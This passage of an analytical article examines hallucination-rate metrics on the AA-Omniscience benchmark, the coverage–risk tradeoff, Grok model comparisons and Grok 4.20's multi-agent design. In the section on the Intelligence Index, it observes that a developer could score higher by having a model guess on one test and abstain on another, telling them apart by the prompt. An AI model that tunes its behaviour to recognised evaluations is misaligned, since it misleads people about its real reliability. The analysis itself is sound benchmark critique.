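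A second model would also get 39 right if it answered everything, but it sorts the questions better. It assigns 90% confidence to 40 of them and 5% to the other 60. With a threshold of 50%, it gives 36 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Its coverage is 40%, the same as the first model's, but its risk is 10% instead of 22.5%. Its hallucination rate is 6%, and its index is 32, an index the first model can't reach with any threshold. Most people would mean this kind of improvement, a lower curve, when they say a model knows its limits.

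At the other extreme is a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It would also get 39 of the 100 questions right if it answered them all, but its curve is flat at 61% risk however many it answers. It could still match Grok 4.20's record hallucination rate of 22% by answering 32 questions picked at random and declining the rest. It would get about 12.5 right and 19.5 wrong, for an index of about −7. A model can therefore reach a 22% rate without any ability to judge its own answers, although the index would reveal the problem in this case.

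*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* recommends comparing methods at equal coverage or by the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. Artificial Analysis's figures give only one point for each model, with coverage of roughly A + H(1 − A) and risk of E. If one model answers more questions than another with a lower error share, it is better at that level of coverage, but the advantage could come from knowing more facts as well as from judging them better. If it answers fewer questions with a lower error share, it may only have moved along the same curve.

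Artificial Analysis could trace more of the curve by running the questions several times, each with a different stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues did this with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and found that models abstained more as the threshold rose.

Psychologists who study perception have long made the same distinction. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses their terms, calling the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones "sensitivity" and the position of the threshold the "criterion". In its tests of three models at seven temperature settings, changing the temperature changed both, so even a simple adjustment can affect more than a model's caution.

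*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies this analysis to agents that must decide whether to carry out a task or hold back. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, sensitivity hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the threshold shifted clearly towards acting. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.78, and the newer model was also readier to act. The companies differed most consistently in where they set the threshold. The tests used tasks and not closed-book questions, but they show that both sensitivity and the threshold can change between real versions of a model.

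### The model that never answers

A model that declined every question would score 0 on both the Omniscience Index and the hallucination rate. When Artificial Analysis launched the test, only three of the 36 models it evaluated scored above zero on the index, so a model that always declined would have ranked fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

They reply that no real model behaved this way. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. This addresses the worry about a model that answers nothing, but a developer can benefit without going that far. In the 100-question example, the model that attempts only 20 questions scores 18, ahead of the version that attempts 60.

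The fourth place also makes some sense. A model with a negative index gives more wrong answers than right ones, and on questions this hard, a user who can't check the answers might be better off with no answer. The ranking may look strange partly because most models at launch guessed wrong so often.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a model that answered nothing would still score 0. In the running example, answering everything would score 8.5 instead of −22. The best policy would still be to answer only the questions above 50% confidence, because the next group, at 30%, is just below the new threshold of one third.

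A lower penalty would also change how models rank. With the accuracy and hallucination rates published at launch, GPT-5 scores about −10 and Claude Haiku 4.5 about −6. If the penalty were halved, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 5. Each order reflects a different view of how much harm a wrong answer does, and neither is more correct.

### The incentive in the Intelligence Index

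Many readers will see only the broader Intelligence Index, which doesn't use the Omniscience Index. Version 5.0.1 instead gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so AA-Omniscience contributes 10A + 5(1 − H) points out of a possible 15.

These weights imply a threshold of their own, which Artificial Analysis doesn't publish but which follows from the formula. Suppose a model answers one more question that it would otherwise have declined. If it is right, accuracy goes up, but the hallucination rate also rises slightly because the pool of questions it didn't get right has shrunk. If it is wrong, accuracy stays the same and the hallucination rate rises by more. Weighing these effects by the model's confidence, answering pays when that confidence exceeds:

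1 / [2(1 − A) + (1 − H)]

The threshold is about 0.44 for a model with 27% accuracy and a 17% hallucination rate. At the figures reported for Grok 4.5, 52% accuracy and a 54% hallucination rate, it is about 0.70. The first model would gain by answering a little more often than is best for its Omniscience Index score, and the second by abstaining considerably more often. The threshold rises with accuracy because each new mistake then counts against a smaller pool.

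When accuracy is high enough and the hallucination rate is also high, the formula gives a threshold above 1, which no answer can meet. For example, a model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, gets 140 wrong and declines 60 earns 9.5 points. If it then correctly answers ten of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 81%, but its hallucination rate goes from 70% to 74% and its total falls to 9.4. This can happen only when the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions the model doesn't get right, which requires accuracy above 50%.

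Abstaining also earns more than it should. A model that answered no questions would get 5 of the 15 points, all for not hallucinating. The model in the running example would get 3.9 points by answering everything and 7.4 by answering only when it was more than 50% confident. A better threshold would therefore add about 3.5 points on a 100-point index, with no change in the model's knowledge.

Artificial Analysis introduced these weights after Grok 4.20's record in March, so xAI can't have tuned that model to them. For newer models, the weights compete with other incentives in the same index. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions also weighted at 10%, gives credit only for correct answers, so a model should always guess when unsure. To get a high total, a developer needs a model that guesses when unsure on HLE-Diamond but abstains when unsure on AA-Omniscience, and the instruction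 to admit ignorance lets the model tell the two tests apart.

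## Comparisons with earlier and later models

The table compares the 22% score with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Grok models from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from published scores. All figures in the last two columns are also calculated, ignoring partially correct replies. "Questions answered" is the total of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index | Questions answered | Error share |
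|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 16% | 26% | −6* | 38% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 64% | 0* | 78% | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning) | Mar 2026 | 35% or less* | 22% | 20 or less* | 50% or less | 29% or more |
| Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning) | Apr 2026 | 27%* | 17% | 15* | 39% | 31% |
| Grok 4.3 | Apr 2026 | 35% | 25% | 18 | 51% | 32% |
| Grok 4.5 | Jul 2026 | 52% | 54% | 26 | 78% | 33% |
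| Grok 4.6 (version 1.1 of the test) | Aug 2026 (release) | 46% | 40% | 25* | 68% | 32% |

The scores for Haiku and Grok 4 are the ones Jackson and colleagues published at launch. Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 third, behind Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5.1, which shows that its Index was just above zero before rounding. With its accuracy later revised to 41%, Grok 4's error share would be 48%.

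The 27% accuracy for v2 is Grok 4.3's 35% minus the 8-point gain over v2 that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April. Rounding could put v2's accuracy at 26% or 28%, and its error share between about 30% and 33%, so the differences between the last four error shares in the table are too small to be meaningful.

Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.6 on the revised test, which has different questions. Its page *Grok 4.6* lists an accuracy of 46.23% and a non-hallucination rate of 60.26% at the model's highest effort setting. xAI, which Artificial Analysis now calls SpaceXAI, has since released Grok 4.7.

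### The accuracy of the March version

The leaderboard sets a limit on how accurate the record-setting version of March can have been. On 24 April 2026 Jackson and colleagues listed the three highest Index scores as 33, 26 and 20, all from other companies' models. Grok 4.20 0309 was on the same leaderboard, so its Index was 20 or lower. With a hallucination rate of 22%, a model needs an accuracy of about 34% to reach an Index of 20:

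100 × [0.344 − 0.22 × (1 − 0.344)] = 20

Allowing for rounding, the March version answered at most about 35% of the questions correctly. That is lower than either figure for Grok 4's accuracy, so xAI's record-low hallucination rate came with fewer correct answers.

The true figure was probably lower than the limit. If the March version's accuracy was 28%, close to v2's, it gave about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions, its Index was about 12 and its error share was 36%. Its error share would have reached Grok 4's 50% only if its accuracy was as low as 18%. The 7 April revision would then have raised accuracy by nine points while also lowering the hallucination rate, which seems unlikely for a revision that kept the same model name and date stamp.

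Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2* lists a reasoning and a non-reasoning variant of the model but gives no AA-Omniscience score for either. On the April leaderboard, the two reasoning variants of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rates, followed by MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 25%. Any non-reasoning variant that Artificial Analysis had tested by then therefore had a rate of about 25% or higher. The non-reasoning variant had either a rate in that range or no score, so AA-Omniscience did not support xAI's slogan on the page for that variant.

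Reasoning doesn't lower the rate in every model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, did slightly better without it.

### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.20

Per 100 questions, Grok 4 gave about 39 right answers and 39 wrong ones, while Grok 4.20 v2 gave about 27 right and 12 wrong. The newer model answered half as many questions, but fewer than one in three of its answers were wrong, compared with one in two for Grok 4.

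Grok 4.20 v2 can't have achieved its results by declining questions at random. If Grok 4 had withheld half of its answers at random, it would have been left with about 20 right and 20 wrong. Grok 4.20 v2 instead gave 12 fewer right answers and 27 fewer wrong ones than Grok 4, so right answers made up about 31% of the net loss. A user who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one benefits from this change, and the Index rose by about 15 points.

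Making Grok 4 more selective about what it answers, without teaching it anything new, can reduce its error share by about as much as the move from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 v2 did. When Kalai and colleagues had Grok 4 check two answers against each other, it gave up 13 right answers and 32 wrong ones per 100 questions, so 29% of the answers it gave up were right. Its error share fell from 49% to 29%, compared with a fall from 50% to 31% between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 v2. That experiment used SimpleQA, an easier test for Grok 4, and the close match may be partly luck.

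Grok 4.20 may also have been less accurate because it knew less than Grok 4. If it was a smaller model, some of the 12 lost answers may have been facts it never learned rather than facts it withheld. In that case, it was better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones than the raw exchange suggests. xAI hasn't disclosed the size of Grok 4.20, so the scores can't distinguish missing knowledge from withheld answers.

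The comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 is cleaner because Haiku and Grok 4.20 v2 answered nearly the same share of the questions, 38% and 39%. Per 100 questions, Haiku gave 16 right answers and 22 wrong ones, while Grok gave 27 and 12, so Grok did much better. The headline comparison of 22% with 25% made Grok's advantage look small because the hallucination rate leaves out right answers, and Grok had far more of them. The same is probably true of the March version. The share of its answers that were wrong would have matched Haiku's 58% only if its accuracy had been about 14%.

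### From Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.6

xAI gave up some of its lead on the hallucination rate within weeks. Artificial Analysis described Grok 4.3's extra accuracy as coming "at the cost of" a non-hallucination rate 8 points lower than v2's. Counted in answers, the exchange was favourable. Grok 4.3 gave about eight more right answers per 100 questions and four more wrong ones.

Grok 4.5 went much further in the same direction. It answered 78 of every 100 questions, twice as many as v2's 39. Its hallucination rate was 54%, more than three times v2's 17%, but 33% of its answers were wrong, almost the same as v2's 31%. A user who got an answer from Grok was therefore about as likely to be misled in July 2026 as in April, although the hallucination rates alone would make it look far less trustworthy.

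A user of Grok 4.5 would also have seen more wrong answers in total, about 26 per 100 questions compared with 12 for v2. v2 could still be the better choice where a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one, as with a drug dose. The Index weights right and wrong answers equally, so Grok 4.5 scores much higher, because it added 25 right answers and only about 14 wrong ones.

A model that answers more questions normally gets a larger share of its answers wrong. Grok 4.5 answered twice as many questions without that increase, most likely because it knew more. A comparison with Grok 4 supports this explanation. Both models answered 78% of the questions, but Grok 4 got half of its answers wrong, while Grok 4.5 got a third wrong. Grok 4.5's hallucination rate was high at 54%, but it did clearly better on the test than Grok 4, which had a rate of 64%.

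With Grok 4.6, the hallucination rate fell to 40% and accuracy fell to 46%. The error share was again about 32%. Across four successive versions of Grok, the share of given answers that were wrong stayed nearly the same, while hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 54%. This could be a coincidence, and there is no sign that xAI was aiming for a fixed share. But most of the movement in Grok's hallucination rate after April reflects how many questions the model answered and how many it got right, with little change in how reliable its answers were.

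### Size and confidence

Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Grok 4.5's higher hallucination rate to its size, calling it "a common pattern that larger models know more but are also more confident". According to Elon Musk, Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters and is three times the size of its predecessor, which would therefore have about 500 billion.

The step from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 fits the pattern, with accuracy up 17 points and the hallucination rate up 29. Part of the increase in the hallucination rate came from a smaller denominator, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't get right. Those questions fell from 65 per 100 to 48. If the number of wrong answers had stayed at 16 per 100 questions, that drop alone would have raised the rate from 25% to 34%. The other 20 points came from about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions.

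To keep its rate at 25%, Grok 4.5 could have given only 12 wrong answers alongside its 52 right ones, so 19% of the answers it gave would have been wrong. Larger models would therefore tend to have higher rates even if they were no more overconfident than small ones.

Calling Grok 4.5 "more confident" is also an interpretation. The test records whether a model answers, and Grok 4.5 answered more often than Grok 4.3. Overconfidence would have raised the share of its answers that were wrong, but that share was about the same as Grok 4.3's, so its greater readiness to answer roughly matched its greater knowledge.

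The size explanation doesn't fit Grok 4 well. Musk said in November 2025 that the model had 3 trillion parameters, and Artificial Analysis suggested at the time that its size might explain why it ranked first in accuracy. Grok 4.5 is half as large, by Musk's figures, but it answered 52% of the questions correctly, against 39% for Grok 4. Better training data or methods must have more than made up for the smaller size. The two models answered the same share of the questions, so halving the size didn't make the newer model decline more of them either.

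Across companies, model size predicts accuracy better than it predicts hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that accuracy in the launch results rose with model size but hallucination rates did not. Later entries on the leaderboard fit this pattern. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed hallucination rates of 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B. If the names follow the usual convention, the first model has 3 billion parameters and the second has 39 billion, 13 times as many, though it uses only 5 billion of them for any one word.

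The most accurate models of the summer fit the pattern of higher accuracy with more guessing. Around August, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 with the highest accuracy, 65%, and an Index of 43. Those scores imply 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 63%. However, its error share was only about 25%, lower than that of any Grok model in the table whose accuracy is known. Larger models may be more likely to have high hallucination rates, but developers still have considerable control over those rates.

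### The record after March 2026

Grok 4.20 v2 still held the record on 30 April, when Artificial Analysis compared it with Grok 4.3.

By about August, a much smaller model had the lowest rate. Artificial Analysis put MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates a billion parameters, at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12% and Command A+ at 14%. MiniCPM5-1B answers directly, without a reasoning stage. At that rate, it gave at most one wrong answer per 100 questions, but its usefulness depends on how many it got right. With the same 1% hallucination rate, about 8% of the answers it gave would be wrong if it got 10% of the questions right, and half would be wrong if it got only 1% right.

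The list of lowest rates changed again in October, when Artificial Analysis introduced new questions in version 1.1. The three lowest rates on that version are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. MiniCPM5-1B and the two G9v3 models are no longer in the top three. At their old rates, all three would have ranked ahead of Command A+, so the firm probably hadn't run them on the new version. Argon's 4% is the lowest rate on version 1.1, but the firm recorded a lower one on an earlier version.

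The November report by Voss gives Carbon a rate of 4.2%, but the firm's own page lists 11%, and that is the figure to use. The 4.2% most likely belongs to Argon. It rounds to Argon's 4%, and Argon could have met the report's requirement of 45% accuracy. Argon's Net Score was no higher than the third-place model's 46, so its accuracy was at most about 49%. If its accuracy was between 45% and 49%, 4% to 5% of its answers were wrong.

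Voss also cites Stanford's AI Index 2026 for the statement that Grok, the best of 25 models, hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. That statement uses the wrong denominator, because the 22% is a share of the questions Grok did not answer correctly. If the March version's accuracy was 28%, it gave wrong answers to about 16% of all questions.

### Low rates with high accuracy

Grok 4.20 had a low hallucination rate but also low accuracy, and the same is most likely true of MiniCPM5-1B. Google's models suggest that developers can achieve a low hallucination rate without giving up accuracy.

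Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released in November 2025, answered about 54% of questions correctly, well ahead of Grok 4, but had a hallucination rate of 88%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 40 wrong answers and declined to answer only five or six. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was nearly as accurate. In early March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed its accuracy as 55%, against 56% for its predecessor on the updated leaderboard. Its Index score of 33 in April implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 50%, roughly 38 points below its predecessor's.

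Gemini's hallucination rate fell nearly as much as Grok's did between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, with far fewer right answers lost. Per 100 questions, Grok gave 27 fewer wrong answers and 12 fewer right ones, while Gemini gave about 18 fewer wrong answers and at most one fewer right one. Raising the confidence threshold for answering would normally have lost more right answers on its own, so Google must also have improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or taught it enough new facts to make up for the loss.

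By April 2026, Grok 4.20 v2 held the record for the lowest hallucination rate at 17%, compared with about 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But 29% of the answers Gemini gave were wrong, against 31% of Grok's, a difference too small to matter, and Gemini gave twice as many right answers. Gemini was therefore the better choice for almost any purpose that called for factual recall, despite its higher hallucination rate.

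High accuracy didn't guarantee few wrong answers. On the same leaderboard, Jackson and colleagues listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy, 57%, and an Index of 20. It therefore gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, 15 more than Gemini, and had an error share of 39%.

Gemini 4 Carbon combined the two strengths. With H for the hallucination rate and I for the Index divided by 100, the identity between the published scores gives its accuracy:

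Accuracy = (I + H) / (1 + H) = (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11 = 0.59

Carbon thus got about 59% of the questions right and less than 5% wrong, and declined to answer most of the rest. Its error share was about 7%, less than a quarter of Grok 4.20 v2's. It also answered 63% of the questions, compared with 39% for v2. Voss had described the model as unreleased, but Google DeepMind has since released it.

Carbon still left some questions unanswered that a model that abstains less often could answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, 68%, and a Net Score of 46, which means about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. With a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer instead of 1, Carbon would score about 56 and Fable 5.1 about 57.

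### Several changes at once

None of these comparisons can show what caused the difference in results. Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 probably differed in size, training data, later training and the way they reason, all of which can affect how much a model knows and how readily it answers. Even Grok 4.3 and v2, released within a month of each other, differed in more than one respect. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.3 used about 44% more output tokens than v2 to complete the Intelligence Index, so longer reasoning could explain some of its extra accuracy.

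Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniCPM5-1B had hallucination rates of 24.7% and 1%, respectively, while answering directly, so a model can achieve a low rate without extended reasoning or a team of agents. Either could still have helped Grok 4.20.

The two versions of Grok 4.20 offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they probably share the same underlying model. Between March and April the hallucination rate fell by five points, more than the lead over Haiku that had made the March result a record. If the underlying model was the same, xAI could change the rate that much by adjusting it, without training a new one.

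The new question set complicates comparisons between results from before and after October 2026, but perhaps not by much. Command A+ had a hallucination rate of 14% on the old questions in about August and the same rate on version 1.1. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy rose from 67% to 68% and its Index from 43 to 46, which implies that its hallucination rate fell from about 73% to 69%. Two models are a small sample, and both hallucination rates for Fable 5.1 are calculated from rounded scores. Grok's rate fell by 14 points between Grok 4.5 on the old questions and Grok 4.6 on the new ones. That is several times the change for either of the other two models, so most of the drop probably came from changes to Grok rather than the new questions.

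## Which Grok 4.20 was tested, and what its multi-agent system does

Artificial Analysis almost certainly measured Grok 4.20's record-low hallucination rate on the single model, not on the multi-agent variant, in which several copies work together. If the multi-agent design lowered that rate, it must have done so indirectly, most plausibly through training.

### Releases from February to April 2026

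xAI launched the first public version, a beta with four agents, on grok.com on 17 February 2026. That date comes from the reseller APIYI, because xAI's release notes don't mention the beta. BestHub's *Grok 4.20 Returns* reports that xAI launched it without a blog post and that it had a mechanism for weekly improvements driven by users. If the model changed every week, the February beta may have hallucinated at a different rate from the version Artificial Analysis tested in March.

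In March xAI opened Grok 4.20 to developers through its API, or application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. For that month, xAI's *Release Notes* announce that "Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.20 Multi-agent are live", without giving a day. Vercel dates the multi-agent variant to 9 March, while OpenRouter, another reseller, gives 31 March, which may be the day it added the model to its own catalogue. The earlier date fits the number 0309 in the variants' names. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, xAI adds a date to the name of a fixed snapshot of a model. The three March snapshots were:

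| Variant | xAI's identifier | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | grok-4.20-0309-reasoning | One model works through the problem, then replies |
| Non-reasoning | grok-4.20-0309-non-reasoning | One model replies straight away |
| Multi-agent | grok-4.20-multi-agent-0309 | Four or 16 agents work on the request, and one of them writes the reply |

The revision that Artificial Analysis calls "v2" followed on 7 April. xAI's release notes have no entry for it, so "v2" may be the firm's own name for an update xAI did not announce.

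xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), in which the company reports safety tests and outlines how it built the model, has the same date, 7 April. Most of its results come from what xAI calls the "final deployed checkpoint", meaning the saved version of the model that it released. That version could be v2, so the card's results may not apply exactly to the model that set the record in March.

### How the multi-agent system works

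In xAI's *Multi Agent*, a page of its documentation for developers, the company presents the system as a tool for research tasks that take many steps. A request goes through these stages:

1. The developer chooses four or 16 agents. In most programming tools this is done through the "reasoning effort" setting, where low and medium start four agents and the two higher levels start 16.
2. The agents work on the request in parallel and discuss it. They specialise in different parts of the job, such as searching the web, analysing data or putting the findings together.
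3. If the developer has switched on xAI's built-in tools, the agents can search the web and posts on X, run code and look through collections of uploaded documents.
4. A leader agent combines the discussion into one answer and sends it to the user.

xAI recommends four agents for focused questions and 16 for broad research, which uses far more tokens. Developers pay for the tokens of every agent, including those whose work they never see.

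The user receives only the leader's tool calls and final answer. xAI encrypts the other agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs. A developer can request this encrypted material so that the agents keep their full context in a longer conversation, but can't read it. Outsiders therefore can't check how often one agent corrects another.

xAI doesn't explain how many rounds the discussion lasts, whether the agents answer separately before they see each other's work, or what the leader does when they disagree. These details would matter a great deal for hallucination. Suppose four agents name four different counties for the Arkansas farm. A leader that takes the disagreement as a warning will say that it doesn't know, while one that picks the most confident agent will probably give a wrong answer. Agreement isn't proof either, because copies of one model can share the same false belief.

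### Harper, Benjamin and Lucas

Press accounts give the four agents names and roles. According to BestHub, Grok coordinates, Harper checks facts, Benjamin handles logic, programming and mathematics, and Lucas brainstorms. The accounts differ most on Lucas. A guide from APIYI calls it the "Creative & Balance Expert", responsible for writing and user experience. awesome-ai-radar's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20 with Built-In Multi-Agent Debate System* describes a creative agent with "built-in contrarianism", which would make Lucas the agent that challenges the others.

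xAI's documentation confirms the number of agents, the leader and the division of labour, but it doesn't use these names or describe a permanent fact-checker or sceptic. The names may still be genuine, since separate accounts agree on them and they could come from the app.

The claim that the agents debate has better support. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* quotes the launch announcement, which described "four independent agents" that "debate each other". The documentation uses the milder "discuss and collaborate". Neither wording shows that the agents systematically challenge each other's facts.

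According to the system card, xAI left the multi-agent mode out of an honesty test because the test has to replace the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Replacing it would have interfered with "each subagent's instructions". The agents therefore have their own instructions, as the press accounts suggest, but xAI hasn't published them.

LatestLY also reproduces a 19 March post in which Elon Musk urged people to try "Grok 4.20 Heavy". According to awesome-ai-radar, Heavy is the mode with 16 agents. That matches the larger setup in xAI's documentation, which doesn't use the name "Heavy".

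### The variant that set the record

Artificial Analysis attributes the 22% hallucination rate to "Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)", which matches xAI's identifier for the reasoning variant. The name alone is strong evidence that this variant was tested, and the tested product's features also support that conclusion.

One such feature is function calling, which lets a model use the developer's own software, for example to look up a customer's account. The version Artificial Analysis tested supports it, according to its *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The multi-agent variant does not, according to xAI and OpenRouter. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* advertises function calling, but xAI is the better authority on its own product.

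Artificial Analysis also tested Grok 4.20 on tasks that depend on function calling. In one, a telecom support simulation, the model had to operate a simulated company's systems, and it scored 97%. The multi-agent variant couldn't have taken that test in the usual way. This doesn't prove which variant answered the AA-Omniscience questions, but the firm reported both results for the same model.

gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Beta* says outright that Artificial Analysis had tested the reasoning and non-reasoning variants but not the multi-agent one. It is a commentary blog and gives no source for this, but the v2 listing from Artificial Analysis has no multi-agent variant either. There is no sign that anyone has published an AA-Omniscience score for the multi-agent product.

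According to gu-log, how to benchmark a team of agents fairly is itself a research problem. That worry is reasonable for long tasks with tools, but less so for AA-Omniscience, because the grader receives only a short final reply and xAI says the agents can work without tools, using their own knowledge. Artificial Analysis could therefore give the same closed-book questions to teams of four and 16 agents, though it would cost more.

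Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, did test the multi-agent variant and listed it under a separate name. AIgazine reports that it came 7th for search, 11th for text and 22nd for images. Those ranks are weak evidence of how often it abstains, since users may well prefer a confident wrong answer to "I don't know".

Vercel writes that the multi-agent variant has "the same low hallucination rates" as the other variants, but gives no figures.

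### Could the reasoning variant contain a hidden team?

xAI could in principle run several agents inside the reasoning variant without saying so. Nothing in its documents suggests this. In the system card it treats single-agent and multi-agent as two modes of one model and reports some results for each. Vercel recommends the reasoning and non-reasoning variants to customers who want a single agent.

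The reasoning model's entry in Microsoft's Azure catalogue could mislead readers because it mentions support for both single-agent and multi-agent use. This probably means developers can build the model into either kind of system. Almost any modern language model can serve as one agent in a multi-agent system that a developer builds.

Token use is also evidence against the reasoning variant secretly running several agents. Lower prices explain only part of the 70% fall in the cost of running the Intelligence Index. gu-log puts the price cuts at 60% for output tokens and a third for input tokens, so even if the whole bill had been for output, Grok 4.20 must have used at least a quarter fewer tokens than Grok 4. Four agents would normally use more, and xAI charges for all of them in the product that it says uses them. xAI could have run extra agents in the reasoning variant without charging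 for them, but it would then have been giving away a feature that it also sells.

xAI's own test of overconfidence is more informative, because it compares the two modes directly. The company gave the model questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, and asked for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. It sorted the replies into ten bands by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and combined the gaps into one calibration error. A model that claimed 90% confidence every time but got only 32% right would have an error of 0.58.

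That was Grok 4's error. xAI reports 0.19 for Grok 4.20 as a single agent and 0.26 for the multi-agent mode. The multi-agent mode therefore improved less than the single agent and was somewhat worse at judging its own answers. One possible reason is that agents that agree become more confident without becoming more accurate, though xAI offers no explanation.

The result is limited evidence about the 22%. xAI says it gave both modes access to its internal tools during its evaluations, so this may not have been a closed-book test. Stating low confidence is also different from abstaining, because a model can report 20% confidence and still answer. But if the agents were the main reason Grok 4.20 is better at distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't, the team would probably have the lower error.

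### Where the 65% comes from

The popular argument that the multi-agent system explains Grok 4.20's low hallucination rate rests largely on a claim that the agents cut hallucinations by 65%. According to awesome-ai-radar, xAI says "cross-agent verification" lowered the rate from about 12% to 4.2%. APIYI repeats the 65% figure, while BestHub attributes it to an X user.

The figures claimed for Grok 4.20 almost certainly come from an earlier model, Grok 4.1. In November 2025, three months before the four-agent beta, VentureBeat reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast to 4.22% for Grok 4.1, a 65% reduction. Both rates and the percentage match the claim about Grok 4.20.

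The test was also very different from AA-Omniscience. According to xAI's announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company sampled real information-seeking questions from users and ran the non-reasoning versions of both models with web search. It broke each reply into individual factual claims, calculated the share that contained major or minor errors, and averaged that share across replies.

This method gives short replies as much weight as long ones. If one reply has two claims, one of them wrong, and another has 20, all correct, their error rates are 50% and 0%. The average is 25%, although only one of the 22 claims is wrong.

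The 4.2% is therefore a share of all the claims the model made, including correct ones, with the web available to check them. Grok 4.20's 22% is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly from memory, so comparing the two figures can't show whether Grok's hallucination rate rose or fell.

xAI's announcement doesn't mention a team of agents in this comparison. It attributes the improvement to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, where it had focused on reducing factual errors. It also ran FActScore, a public set of 500 biography questions, on which VentureBeat gives a fall in errors from 9.89% to 2.97%. The 65% is thus better evidence for the rival explanation. A few months before Grok 4.20, xAI had cut factual errors substantially by changing how it trained a model.

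### Where the 83% may come from

Another claim is that Grok 4.20 scored 83% on an internal xAI hallucination test. Neither the Grok 4.1 announcement nor the Grok 4.20 system card includes this score.

Two results from Artificial Analysis could explain the 83% score. On the April leaderboard, Jackson and colleagues gave v2 a hallucination rate of 17%, which is a non-hallucination rate of 83%. The March version scored 82.9% on IFBench, which tests instruction following, and this also rounds to 83%. The leaderboard result is the more likely source because it concerns hallucination, but the IFBench result was available a month earlier. In either case, the score would come from an outside firm and describe a single model with reasoning.

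### Could the agents have trained the single model?

The multi-agent system could explain the low hallucination rate even if Artificial Analysis tested only a single model. xAI could have used several agents to produce training examples, then trained one model to answer as the group would, a method called distillation.

xAI might give four agents a factual question and compare their answers. If the answers match, the shared answer would become the training example. If all four differ, the example would become "I don't know". After many such examples, the single model may learn to recognise the kind of question on which its copies would disagree, and abstain without running them.

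This version of the explanation is consistent with nearly all the evidence above. If it is right, the tested product would still be called "Reasoning", its token use wouldn't rise, and the single agent would be well calibrated. Disagreement between answers is also a useful signal to learn from. When Kalai and colleagues made Grok 4 abstain whenever two of its answers disagreed, most of the answers it withheld were wrong.

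xAI had the means to do this. The February beta was already producing answers from four agents, and an earlier multi-agent product, Grok 4 Heavy, had been on sale since 2025 for $300 a month, the price given in *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Grok 4.1 offers a partial precedent. xAI says that it used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models", meaning that advanced models able to carry out tasks in several steps graded the new model's replies during training. It mentions this in connection with style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. A model that grades another is not the same as a team whose answers a single model learns to copy, but it shows that xAI already used agents to shape a simpler model.

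### What xAI has disclosed about training

The system card describes Grok 4.20's training in only one paragraph. xAI first trained the model on public data, data from other companies and "data generated internally", then trained it further to improve particular knowledge and skills. In the last stage, xAI used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for good ones. The rewards came from "human and synthetic" signals.

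Internally generated data could include the output of agent teams, and a synthetic reward could depend on whether several agents agree. But both phrases could also describe many other methods, and xAI doesn't say that it used either of these two.

The card gives more detail about a method that doesn't require multiple agents. During training, a language model judged how serious any undesirable behaviour was, and xAI reduced the reward accordingly. The same part of the card lists overconfidence among the harmful tendencies xAI assesses. xAI doesn't say outright that it penalised overconfidence, but such a penalty would have taught the model to guess less often. It should also have reduced calibration error, which fell from 0.58 to 0.19. Direct training is therefore the better-documented explanation, though it isn't proven.

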